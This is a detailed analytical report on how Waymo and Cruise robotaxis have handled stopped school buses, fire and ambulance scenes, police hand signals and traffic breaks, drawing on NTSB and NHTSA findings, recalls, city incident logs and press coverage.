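At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The street has two through lanes each way and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

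After stopping, the Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane next to the Waymo. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

The car was right to stop cautiously and request help. That it needed help suggests weak perception, though, because flashing lights and two stop arms in clear daylight are about as obvious as these signals get. The immediate cause was a support failure, since the car would have stayed where it was if the worker had answered correctly. The fault in recall 25E084 does not match this incident, because nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to get out of the way.

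The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account does not include what the worker saw. The image may have been poor, a passing car may have hidden part of the bus, or the worker may have misread a clear image. Senator Markey's doubt that a car will reject bad advice is based on this case, but the case does not support his criticism of remote staff abroad, because the worker was in the United States.

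The procedure matters as much as the worker's mistake, because a single "No" was enough to release the car even though it had stopped for the bus and the bus's signals were still on. A second check before passing any stopped school bus would have taken a few seconds. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria its software or remote staff use to decide that a car may pass one.

*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Waymo asked the question because other vehicles were passing the bus, but the NTSB gives the order of events without making that connection. If Shepardson is right, the software was using other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the signals. That is often sensible, for example when traffic is flowing round a broken-down lorry, but here it would have been misleading because the other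 drivers were breaking the law.

Two days later, another Waymo passed a stopped school bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB has published too little about that event to determine the cause. The district had counted 24 such incidents by mid-January.

### Whether the remedy worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the fleet (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A recall query can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that a repair failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on the opening document, reports that NHTSA had identified "a large number" of incidents, most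 of them after Waymo finished installing the hotfix on 17 November 2025. NHTSA is keeping the totals confidential.

Incidents could have become rarer even if most of them happened after the hotfix. The faulty release had been on most of the fleet for only about two months before the hotfix, while the period since then is much longer and Waymo has added cars and cities. Austin's figures suggest a decline. The school district recorded 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks to 14 November and five more in the next nine weeks, though those included school holidays. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" may therefore be true, but the law requires a car to stop every time.

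The word "majority" also implies that there were many more incidents than those five. The Austin district had told NHTSA about its first 19 violations. If NHTSA counted them all, a majority after the hotfix means at least 20 later incidents, most of which must have happened after mid-January or outside the district's count. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six recorded by Atlanta's public schools, without dates. NHTSA may also be counting more broadly than the police, since its definition includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm.

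Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This and NHTSA's account can both be true, because the later incidents may have happened mostly during the winter, before a further software change. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Austin's staff found the violations there by reviewing camera footage, not from bus drivers' reports, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In a district without cameras, a lack of citations is weak evidence of how the cars behave.

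The cause of the incidents after the hotfix, as a group, is still undetermined. If the hotfix worked as Waymo described, they are unlikely to be the same priority failure. The best candidate is then trouble recognising the signals, given the light-pattern tests and the car's question on 12 January. The NTSB's final report may settle the matter. Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months from January 2026, so it would appear between early 2027 and early 2028.

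## Emergency vehicles and emergency scenes

What drivers should do when they see an emergency vehicle's flashing lights depends on whether the vehicle is moving. They have to get out of the way of an ambulance coming up behind them with its siren on, but they usually have to stay out of a street blocked by a parked fire engine. Robotaxis have failed at both tasks, and software that improves one may do little for the other.

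### Giving way and keeping out

To give way to an emergency vehicle, an automated driving system has to detect a siren or flashing lights, often before the vehicle comes into view, and work out where they are coming from. It then has to predict the path of a vehicle that may run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road, judge how much room a fire engine needs, and pull over where there is enough. On a street with cars parked along both kerbs, the taxi may have to drive on to the next gap.

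Some objects at a fire or crash scene are hard to detect. A hose lies almost flat on the road, tape and fallen wires are thin, and smoke has no fixed shape. Even a system that detects all of them still has to infer that the street is closed, although there may be no sign or barrier. It also has to estimate how far the closure extends and predict what the crew will do next, such as fill a flat hose with water or reverse a ladder truck into what looks like an open lane.

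Both tasks conflict with the cars' usual response to uncertainty. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* explains that Waymo and Cruise designed their cars to stop and wait for instructions when unsure. A stopped car is unlikely to hit anyone, and most of the time it only annoys other drivers. But if it blocks an ambulance on a narrow street, the patient has to wait until someone moves the car. At a fire, it may be where the crew needs to lay a hose or raise a ladder. San Francisco's fire department has told regulators that a fire can double in size in a minute, so even a short stop can matter.

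The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides for a hearing at California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, lists the duties of drivers in the state. They must yield to an emergency vehicle approaching with lights and siren, or face a $490 fine and a point on their licence. They must not drive over a fire hose, and they must not stop in a junction or within 15 feet of a fire station driveway. A robotaxi that stops there because it is uncertain can therefore break the law.

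### The San Francisco fire department's log

The best early records come from San Francisco, where firefighters wrote up many of their encounters with robotaxis. They used a form called "Unusual Occurrence" until June 2023, when the department renamed it "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Mission Local (2023) counted about 55 reports by early August 2023, most of them since May. Waymo and Cruise were expanding at the time, so the increase does not show that the software was getting worse.

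There is less evidence from 2022. Guzman (2023) reports in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* that a Cruise car ran over a hose in use at a fire that June. City officials counted 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of the year, but few of them happened at emergencies. In January 2023, firefighters smashed the front window of another Cruise car to stop it from driving over a hose.

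The city's slides sort the 2023 reports by what the car did. Some cars stopped in front of crews on their way to an emergency or blocked the way in or out of a fire station. Others drove into fire department operations, behaved unpredictably nearby, or hit or nearly hit firefighters and their equipment. One car appeared to chase a fire truck, according to SFist (2023). The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* mentions cars that drove through emergency tape into fallen electrical wires.

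At about 10:05 p.m. on 11 March 2023, the crew of Truck 3 found two Cruise cars blocking Geary Street. The crew was returning from a call, not responding to an emergency, so the report records no delayed rescue. The San Francisco Fire Department (2023) papers also include comments from officers who reviewed the reports. In January, one officer called a different incident "totally unacceptable" and grounds for stopping the programme.

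Mission Local describes another 2023 scene, in which a Waymo failed to recognise a fire hose and did not stop even when a police officer lit a flare. The police eventually got the car into "park" in the middle of the junction. The officer's account fits either a perception failure, in which the car did not detect the hose and the flare, or an interpretation failure, in which it detected both but did not treat the street as closed.

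The log covers only what crews wrote down, and the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The city knew of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began and thought this was probably a fraction of the total. The reports can also be wrong about details, as a dispute that August showed.

On 14 August 2023 a city bus hit a pedestrian, Sammy Davis, who later died in hospital. A fire department memo said two stalled Cruise cars had blocked two lanes and delayed his ambulance. Cruise showed Understanding AI video of both cars in the same lane and other traffic passing on the right. The front car left before paramedics had loaded Davis into the ambulance. The rear one stayed for about a minute after that, until a fire truck backed up to let the ambulance get around it.

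Two emergency doctors told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay would probably not have changed the outcome for someone so badly hurt, and the department later said that its chief had not attributed the death to Cruise. The memo was wrong about the lanes and unreliable about the cause of death. But even if Davis would have died anyway, the rear car failed by getting stuck at an emergency scene for more than six minutes.

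Understanding AI found at least 68 incidents in the fire department's memos and compared them with more than four million miles driven in the city since the start of 2023, which gives roughly one incident per 60,000 miles. Most miles involve no fire engine, so a fair rate would be per encounter, as with school buses. No count of encounters was available for the driverless cars or for human drivers. The two doctors said that human drivers often get in the way of ambulances, but people rarely stay stopped for six minutes while a crew tries to get past.

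### The Cruise collision with a fire engine

The California Public Utilities Commission voted on 10 August 2023 to let Waymo and Cruise expand, over the objections of the police and fire departments. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was on its way to an emergency. One passenger went to hospital, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). On 18 August, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet.

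The fire engine was moving, so this was a failure to give way, which could have several causes. The car may have detected the siren too late, or detected the engine in time but wrongly predicted its path. It may also have braked correctly with too little distance left. Each cause would need a different fix, and only the last would mean the driving software was mostly not at fault.

The collision was unusual because most of the failures in the log involved no impact. Regulators responded to it within days. A car that blocks a fire engine without touching it can delay firefighters just as much, but the incident leaves less evidence, and current federal rules often don't require a report.

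### Fires in Texas and California

The same kinds of failure have continued with newer software and larger fleets. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes of the Austin Fire Department told city councillors that in October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and became stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water, The Austin Chronicle reported. Holmes said this put firefighters at risk and interfered with their tactics. A human driver who drives over a flat hose may not realise that it will swell and harden within moments, but has far more reason to stop before reaching the engines.

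The Austin case also shows that "keep moving when unsure" would be no better as a general rule than "stop when unsure". The car did its damage by driving into the scene and then reversing over the hose. It is unclear from Holmes's account whether the car had detected the hose.

During an August fire near Redwood City, California, a Waymo got stuck while trying to get round stopped traffic. Remote staff could not get it moving and the company's roadside team did not resolve the problem in time, so a highway patrol officer eventually had to drive it away. Whatever first stopped the car, the failure to move it was a support failure. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which responders had to take control of a Waymo and move it out of traffic.

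San Francisco firefighters have recently described a different pattern. Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco in July 2026 that engines had ended up "nose to nose" with Waymos that seemed to recognise the sirens and then stopped. If he is right, the cars detected the engines but responded wrongly. The software may not have inferred that the engine needed the space the car was in, or it may have ranked stopping above clearing the way. The school bus fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall was the opposite, with cars moving aside when they should have stayed put. A rule for clearing the way therefore needs to distinguish an engine on a call from a bus loading children.

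### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

The most closely examined case began at 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, with the first emergency call about a shooting outside a bar on Austin's West Sixth Street. A gunman killed three people and injured 15 others, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo taxi stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, in front of an ambulance. The taxi was on its way to pick up a rider near the shooting, Waymo confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

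A Waymo robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance, which turned round and took another route. Footage described by Natario (2026) in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* shows the car blocking the road for more than a minute. A police officer got in and told a Waymo operator that the car had to move. The officer took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

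Austin's ambulance service does not believe that the delay affected any patient. It told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that its first crew arrived within 57 seconds and that it sent more than 20 resources in all. This assessment is credible because other crews were already at the scene when the Waymo stopped. A three-minute blockage could still cause harm in a smaller emergency, where there may be only one ambulance.

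A second blockage the same night probably lasted longer, and city officials described it in detail at a council committee meeting on 29 April. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, but four or five Waymos were backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances waiting behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. Waymo's figure of under three minutes and the city's statement in April that the blockage had not affected patient care both refer only to the car on Nueces Street.

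Waymo gave officials a confidential account of the events, so the public record does not show why the software stopped the first car or kept the others waiting. There is clearer evidence that Waymo's support failed. Austin expects operators to set a geofence, a virtual boundary their cars should not cross, about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said that Waymo's was "significantly smaller", and city staff said Waymo also set it up too slowly.

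A prompt geofence might not have prevented the first blockage, because the operator would have had only eight minutes to learn of the shooting, draw the boundary and reroute its cars. It had more time before the second, but a geofence would only have kept new cars out and would not by itself have removed those already inside. A car that cannot follow a police officer's directions may have no quick way to leave.

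City officials treated the shooting as part of a pattern. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reported in March that Austin had received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024. By the April meeting, the city's dashboard listed 248 incidents since 2023 for all robotaxis. The totals cover different companies and periods, so the difference between them does not measure growth. The city does not verify the complaints, which include near misses and collisions unrelated to emergencies.

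### NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026

That summer, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

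Morrison is right that emergency vehicles are common. San Francisco's busiest fire engine alone answers about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. A company with hundreds of cars in such a city should expect them to meet emergency vehicles every day, and it can't reasonably call each failure unforeseeable.

Emergency scenes vary widely. A hose may cross a street at any angle, and an engine may park on the wrong side or face oncoming traffic. Engineers cannot collect an example of every arrangement, so unusual ones are hard for software that learns from data. This is a reason to test the cars on many different scenes before they carry passengers, and to give responders a quick way to move a car that is in the way. The difficulty does not excuse a company that discovers the problem only after a car has blocked an ambulance.

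As in the Cruise case, the term "functional insufficiency" doesn't identify the cause. It would cover both a car that drives over a hose it never detected and a car that stops in front of a fire engine it did detect, but these failures need different fixes.

NHTSA did not say how many incidents there were or name any company or city. Its claim of a "clear pattern" is credible because the agency can demand internal records, but outsiders cannot check how many incidents the pattern includes or which cars are responsible. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that Waymo was clearly the main target, which is likely given the size of its fleet and the incidents of the previous months. Waymo declined to comment.

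The letter was a warning and contained no order. NHTSA said it would schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety problems. A week later it had not opened an investigation into interference with emergency crews, although it often investigates similar concerns. Axios also pointed out that human drivers who obstruct responders can face fines or jail, while it was unclear how NHTSA would penalise a company for the same conduct.

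NHTSA does not appear to have published what the companies told it at the meetings or what they agreed to change. In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, the agency said it was already drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had started work on national performance standards for driverless cars. The guidance would not bind the companies, and the release gave no date for the standards, which might eventually set a requirement.

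City transport officials continued to press NHTSA in September with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), a response to the agency's request for comments on its wider policy for driverless vehicles. In December firefighters in Portland, where Waymo was about to launch, wrote to the city, according to Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026). They asked that Waymo's cars be able to recognise emergency zones before driving in the city without a person at the wheel, and that the cars yield to approaching emergency vehicles. Morrison had called these abilities basic in his letter five months earlier.

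On 16 June, before the letter, Waymo's cars began receiving the software for its recall over freeway construction zones. The software also improved their response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. It would therefore not necessarily help at a fire on a city street.

### What the companies offer responders

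In 2023 Darius Luttropp, then deputy chief of operations at San Francisco's fire department, asked that crews be able to move a stalled car themselves and talk to remote staff without leaning through a window, and that companies automatically receive the locations of emergencies. Understanding AI observed that none of these changes needed a technical breakthrough. By 2026 Waymo had versions of all three.

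By 2023, Waymo already allowed responders to take manual control of its cars, which is useful as a last resort but impractical as a routine solution. The Austin officer used this feature successfully, but it took nearly a minute and required someone who could leave other work at the scene of a mass shooting. Moving a queue of four or five cars this way would take several officers or several trips.

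Communication has been less reliable. Cruise wanted responders to call a toll-free number, but Luttropp said his department did not issue mobile phones to its crews and had no plans to. Waymo was experimenting with sound audible outside the car, and it promoted a QR code on the vehicle as a quick way to make contact. In July 2026, Elias said the code worked only some of the time. Even a reliable code would help with only one car at a time, which is a serious limitation when groups of cars freeze, as they did during a citywide power cut in San Francisco.

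Waymo told Understanding AI that it had an emergency notification system in Phoenix and was setting up a similar one in San Francisco. San Francisco's officials had asked for faster exclusion zones around emergencies, and Austin's experience three years later supports that request. An exclusion zone could prevent many failures even if the cars got no better at interpreting a fire scene. But it depends on the dispatcher and the operator acting before the cars arrive, and it cannot help with an ambulance that is still moving through ordinary traffic.

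Training is the easiest measure for companies to document. Waymo told the CPUC in 2023 that it had trained 2,500 responders in more than 100 sessions, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. San Francisco officials replied that the training did not address the problems crews were having, and that separate courses for each company were a burden. They also said that the cars and the remote staff needed better training. When the city reviewed sample incidents with Waymo and Cruise, both companies acknowledged mistakes by remote staff.

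Crews still need some training so that they know how to disable a damaged car and disconnect its power. In *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) produced a guide for Texas responders, sponsored by the state's transport department. They warned that some information might already be out of date because several operators had started or stopped service in Texas during the 20-month project. Portland's firefighters have also asked for such training. But training responders cannot stop a car from driving into the scene, and it moves part of the cost of the failure from the company to the public.

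Waymo defends its record by saying that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, according to the summary of a CNN investigation in SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). That is true and relevant to the service's overall safety, but it is weak evidence of how well the cars handle emergency scenes, because few rides involve one. Waymo also reported that it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. Some of those calls had sent crews to check on riders who turned out to be drunk and asleep.

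### Rules in Texas and California

Texas has controlled robotaxis at state level since 2017, when Senate Bill 2205 barred cities from making their own rules. Austin can therefore ask Waymo for a 1,000-foot geofence but cannot require one. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate them and suspend or revoke that authorisation. The law was passed before the shooting, but the regulations implementing it drew more attention afterwards. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight.

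The power to suspend an operator is probably the most important change, because it gives the state a penalty that matters to a company with a large fleet. How useful the emergency plans are will depend on whether anyone checks them against what the cars do. San Francisco complained in 2023 that the companies' performance on the street did not match their passenger safety plans. Austin's officials still want faster geofences, better access to company data and a clearer way to issue citations.

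California has begun to close a gap in its traffic law that left police with nobody to ticket when a car had no driver. Police can now cite the car's operator. Los Angeles officials are reportedly backing a separate bill to penalise robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

Supervisor Connie Chan describes San Francisco's proposed charge as a "cost recovery fee", though it is often called a fine. It would apply when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report, which could include a call about a sleeping passenger. In July 2026 the city attorney was still drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the companies had improved over the previous two years but needed to do better.

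A fee based on costs may be small for a company of Waymo's size. It could affect record-keeping more, since the city would need to document each obstruction well enough to send a bill. The fire department had 31 internal reports in July, but that number cannot be compared with the 55 from 2023 because the period it covers is not stated. To collect a fee, officials would also have to show that a particular car had delayed a particular crew. The dispute over the ambulance in August 2023 suggests that companies would respond with their own video.

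## Police hand signals and manual traffic control

When traffic lights fail, or a crash or a stadium crowd overwhelms a junction, a police officer may direct traffic by hand. Drivers must then follow the officer, even if working lights show something different. Traffic lights are much easier for software to follow, because each light stays at its mapped position and keeps showing one of a few colours for as long as that signal applies. An officer moves around and expects drivers to remember gestures that last a second or two.

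### From a raised hand to a stopped car

Suppose a robotaxi has a green light, but an officer in the middle of the junction holds up a palm towards it. The automated driving system first has to detect the officer, who may be partly behind a van. It then has to decide whether this person has the authority to direct traffic. A uniform is good evidence, but road workers and firefighters direct traffic too, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't an officer waves it through a red light. One reasonable answer is to require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to go, because an unnecessary stop at a junction usually delays the car by a few seconds, while crossing on red at the wrong moment can cause a crash.

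The system also has to follow the gesture over time, because a raised hand can be a "stop" signal or just the top of a wave. It has to work out which lane the officer is addressing, often while the officer's other arm is waving on the cross traffic. The planning software has to let the officer's order override a green light. The car then has to keep obeying after the officer lowers the hand and turns to face another lane, until the officer releases it.

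| Step | Possible mistake | What an onlooker would see |
|---|---|---|
| Find the person | The system does not detect the officer | The car follows the lights as if nobody were there |
| Decide on authority | It treats the officer as an ordinary pedestrian, or a prankster as an officer | The car avoids hitting the officer but ignores the signals, or it obeys a passer-by |
| Read the gesture | It confuses "stop" with "go" | The car hesitates, or does the opposite of what the officer wants |
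| Work out the lane | It acts on a signal meant for someone else | The car sets off when the officer releases other traffic |
| Override the light | It ranks the light above the officer | The car waits at red while the officer waves it on, or goes on green against a raised palm |
| Keep obeying | It drops the order too early, or never recognises the release | The car stops correctly and then sets off too soon, or stays put |

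Onlookers can rarely tell which step failed when a driverless taxi doesn't follow a hand signal. After the Austin shooting in March 2026, several Waymos stayed still while police and firefighters waved them on. The cars may not have recognised the waving as an order, or they may have recognised it and still waited for remote staff.

A driverless car can also recognize an order but be unable to carry it out. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the highway patrol was directing drivers to reverse on the freeway during the August 2025 fire near Redwood City. The Waymo could not do so, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving it to a park-and-ride lot. Better gesture recognition might not have helped, because few developers have much reason to train a driving system to reverse along a freeway. Similarly, Hogan points out that police may divert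 a robotaxi onto a road where its operator does not allow it to drive.

### Recognising gestures from video

A common method of gesture recognition uses two neural networks. The first finds the person's joints in each video frame and connects them into a stick figure. The second classifies the sequence of poses as "stop", "go", "turn" or no command. The stick figure makes it easier to ignore clothing and background, so the software is more likely to recognise a gesture from an officer in an unfamiliar uniform. But it also discards the uniform, the hand-held stop sign and the illuminated wand, which are some of the best clues to who has authority and what they want. A driving system therefore needs to combine the poses with the original images.

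An accuracy figure for software that recognizes police gestures is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers tested it. If the same officers appear in both the training and test videos, the software may have learned their personal habits. Stricter tests use people or camera angles that were not in the training data. The angle matters because a robotaxi may see an officer from the side or from behind, and an arm pointing straight at the camera covers only a small part of the image. Gestures that actors perform from a police manual are also easier to classify than those of a working officer, who may just flick two fingers at a lane.

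Many tests also use short clips, each containing one complete gesture. On the road the video is continuous, so the software has to find where each gesture begins and ends. It must also recognise when no one is giving a command, since pedestrians wave to friends and hail taxis far more often than officers direct traffic. Even a perfect score would cover only the third step in the table, because labelling a gesture "stop" does not determine whom the officer is addressing or how long the order lasts.

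Hawkins (2024), in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, reported that an independent evaluation by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to a traffic officer's hand signals. The San Francisco police have had a different experience. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American research organisation for police leaders, quotes an official named Jones as saying that Waymos there have "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", especially around escorts and motorcades.

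Jones described motorcycle officers stopping traffic at a junction to let a motorcade through. A Waymo stopped, then drove around an officer and into the motorcade's lane. The car had evidently detected the motorcycle, since it steered around it, but it may have treated the officer as an obstacle to pass. That would be an interpretation failure, though the car could also have recognised the order to stop and dropped it too soon. Jones gave no count of such incidents, so we can't tell from this account how often they happen. The account is compatible with the 2024 evaluation, because a car can have an ability and still use it unreliably.

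### The recall of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections with manual traffic control. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, the second recall is meant to make the cars respond better to commands from police or other emergency personnel at intersections. That recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed, as it had with the school bus recall a year earlier.

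Waymo's public statement described both recalls as efforts to "strengthen" how its software navigates, which doesn't explain what the software did wrong. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, summarises the manual-control defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers counts 4,488 vehicles, apparently in each recall, covering the whole fleet and both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system.

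Another press report gave 3,871 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, also reports more than 4,400 cars in the closed-lane recall. Waymo gave the 3,871 figure in its earlier recall over freeway construction zones, and someone probably copied it from that filing. Both numbers count cars with the affected software, not cars that disobeyed an officer.

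#### Seeing the signal or continuing to obey it

The evidence suggests that the failure occurs at the last step, continuing to obey. In the collision behind the recall, the car followed the officer's directions at first, so it must have detected the officer and read the gesture well enough to act on it. The trouble began when the officer was out of view. Together with Rivers's description, this suggests that the car stopped on the officer's order, lost sight of the officer and set off before anyone had signaled it to go.

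Reuters's phrase "failed to stay stopped" suggests that the car obeyed an order to stop, then moved while the order still applied. It could also mean that the officer waved the car forward and then signalled it to stop while out of view, though the phrase fits this much less well. In that case, the car missed a new order.

This was not mainly a perception failure, because neither a camera nor a human driver can see an officer through a passing lorry. A human driver would remember the raised palm and assume that the officer was still there. The software apparently either treated the officer's disappearance as the end of the order, which would be an interpretation failure, or kept the order on record but let something such as a green light or a gap in the traffic outweigh it, which would be a priority failure. An interpretation failure is more likely, because losing sight of the officer seems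 to have been the trigger, but only Waymo's records of what the planning software compared could settle which it was.

Hogan lists losing sight of the person directing traffic among possible future problems, although it had already happened in the collision that led to the recall.

The same weakness appeared in a more serious form in the Cruise crash of 2023, when the software lost track of a pedestrian and did not infer that she was still close to the car. Waymo's school bus recall involved a different defect, although it looks similar to a bystander. The bus's signals were still on when the car set off, so fixing that defect would not make a car keep accounting for an officer it can no longer detect.

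A car that remembers an officer's order to stop also needs to know when the order ends. Officers sometimes walk away without waving to each waiting driver, for example when the lights come back on. A car that waits for its own signal to go might then block the junction indefinitely. If the car instead drops the order after a fixed time, it could pull out while a bus is hiding the officer from view. A sensible compromise would be for the car to stay stopped while the officer might still be there, look for other evidence that normal control has resumed, and ask remote assistance if that evidence is unclear. This would make some stops longer, but a delay is better than driving into traffic that an officer has just released.

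#### A similar crash in Austin

This kind of mistake can lead to a crash, as it did in Austin in May 2026. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and entered. An officer had meanwhile sent a car through from the Waymo's right. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two collided. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles were towed.

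The evidence is too weak to identify this crash as the one that led to the recall. The report does not mention anything blocking the officer from view. The Machine Record also lists a headline that connects the recalls to incidents in Phoenix, but the headline comes from the same press report as the doubtful vehicle count.

The description of the Austin crash fits several different mistakes. The Waymo entered "after cross traffic cleared", which is how a driver behaves at a stop sign, so the software may have been waiting for a gap instead of an officer's permission. It may also have taken a wave meant for the other car as its own. Or an officer may have told it to stop and it dropped the order, as in the recall. Waymo's account does not say what signal, if any, the officers gave the Waymo, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is correct.

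Waymo's report describes the passenger car as making contact with the Waymo. That may be accurate about the impact, but it does little to show who was responsible, since the other driver was following police directions. Waymo also recorded that its car was within its approved operating limits, so the company can't argue that its cars were never meant to handle a junction under police control.

### The police traffic break in San Francisco

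Police can also direct traffic with their cars. In a traffic break, or rolling roadblock, one or more highway patrol cars join a freeway, switch on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in front of the patrol cars, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan recalls being confused by a traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police anyway.

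*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports on a video from San Francisco that shows a Waymo trying to get around police cars performing a traffic break in November 2026. Rivers adds that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Rivers dates this to the day after three Waymos entered a construction zone, which would be about 10 November. California's motor vehicle regulator cited the attempt when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways that month.

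The headline is exaggerated, because the police managed to hold the car back, but its attempt to get past them was still dangerous. A traffic break protects people farther down the road, who may be on foot in a lane they believe is empty. They may be well beyond the range of the car's sensors, so the police cars are its only warning. Hogan thinks Waymo's skill at avoiding collisions would have limited the risk, but a worker who expects no traffic could still be in danger.

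The most likely cause is an interpretation failure. The Waymo steered around the police cars, so it had almost certainly detected them as vehicles. It seems to have treated them as slow traffic it could overtake, without inferring from the flashing lights and the weaving that they were holding everyone back. The video doesn't rule out a priority failure, in which the software recognised the roadblock but ranked progress above staying behind it. A perception failure limited to the flashing lights is also possible, though the weaving alone should have discouraged overtaking.

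The traffic break is one of the clearer examples of what people mean when they say robotaxis lack common sense. A driver who has never heard of one can still work out that police officers swerving across every lane with their lights on do not want to be overtaken. The driver needs no special rule, only some idea of what the officers are trying to achieve. Software can learn the pattern from examples, but that would not prove it could interpret the next improvised signal.

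Waymo had finished installing the manual-control update about four days before the incident, but the update did not prevent it. This is not evidence that the update failed, because the recall concerns intersections and a traffic break happens on an open freeway. A moving police car is also not an obvious example of the "closed freeway lane" in the other recall, although Rivers discusses the two together. Judging whether Waymo has fixed the problem therefore requires tests with moving roadblocks, not just junctions and cones.

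### When gestures fail

An officer who cannot direct a robotaxi by hand can try to speak to the company's staff. Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six Page Playbook for Reining in Waymo Robotaxis* (2026) describes a police order that took effect in May 2025. According to the order, a Waymo should pull over when it detects flashing emergency lights, unlock its doors and lower its windows so an officer can talk to a Waymo representative. Officers can also call a hotline at any hour. The order attracted public attention in February 2026, after a Waymo drove into an active police response on Cheshire Bridge Road.

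This procedure suits a traffic stop or the aftermath of a crash, but it is much less useful to an officer in the middle of a junction, who would have to stop controlling the other lanes to walk over to one car. Jones complained that officers could not talk to Waymo's staff from outside the vehicle, and a two-way loudspeaker would shorten the conversation. But the car first has to stop and stay stopped, which the Waymo in the motorcade incident failed to do.

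## Traffic cones, closed lanes and road works

Road crews give most of their instructions with cones, signs and barriers, which drivers have to interpret. Robotaxis have made opposite mistakes with these instructions. In 2023 a single cone could keep a robotaxi stopped for no good reason, and in 2026 robotaxis drove between rows of cones into freeway lanes where people were working.

### A cone on the bonnet

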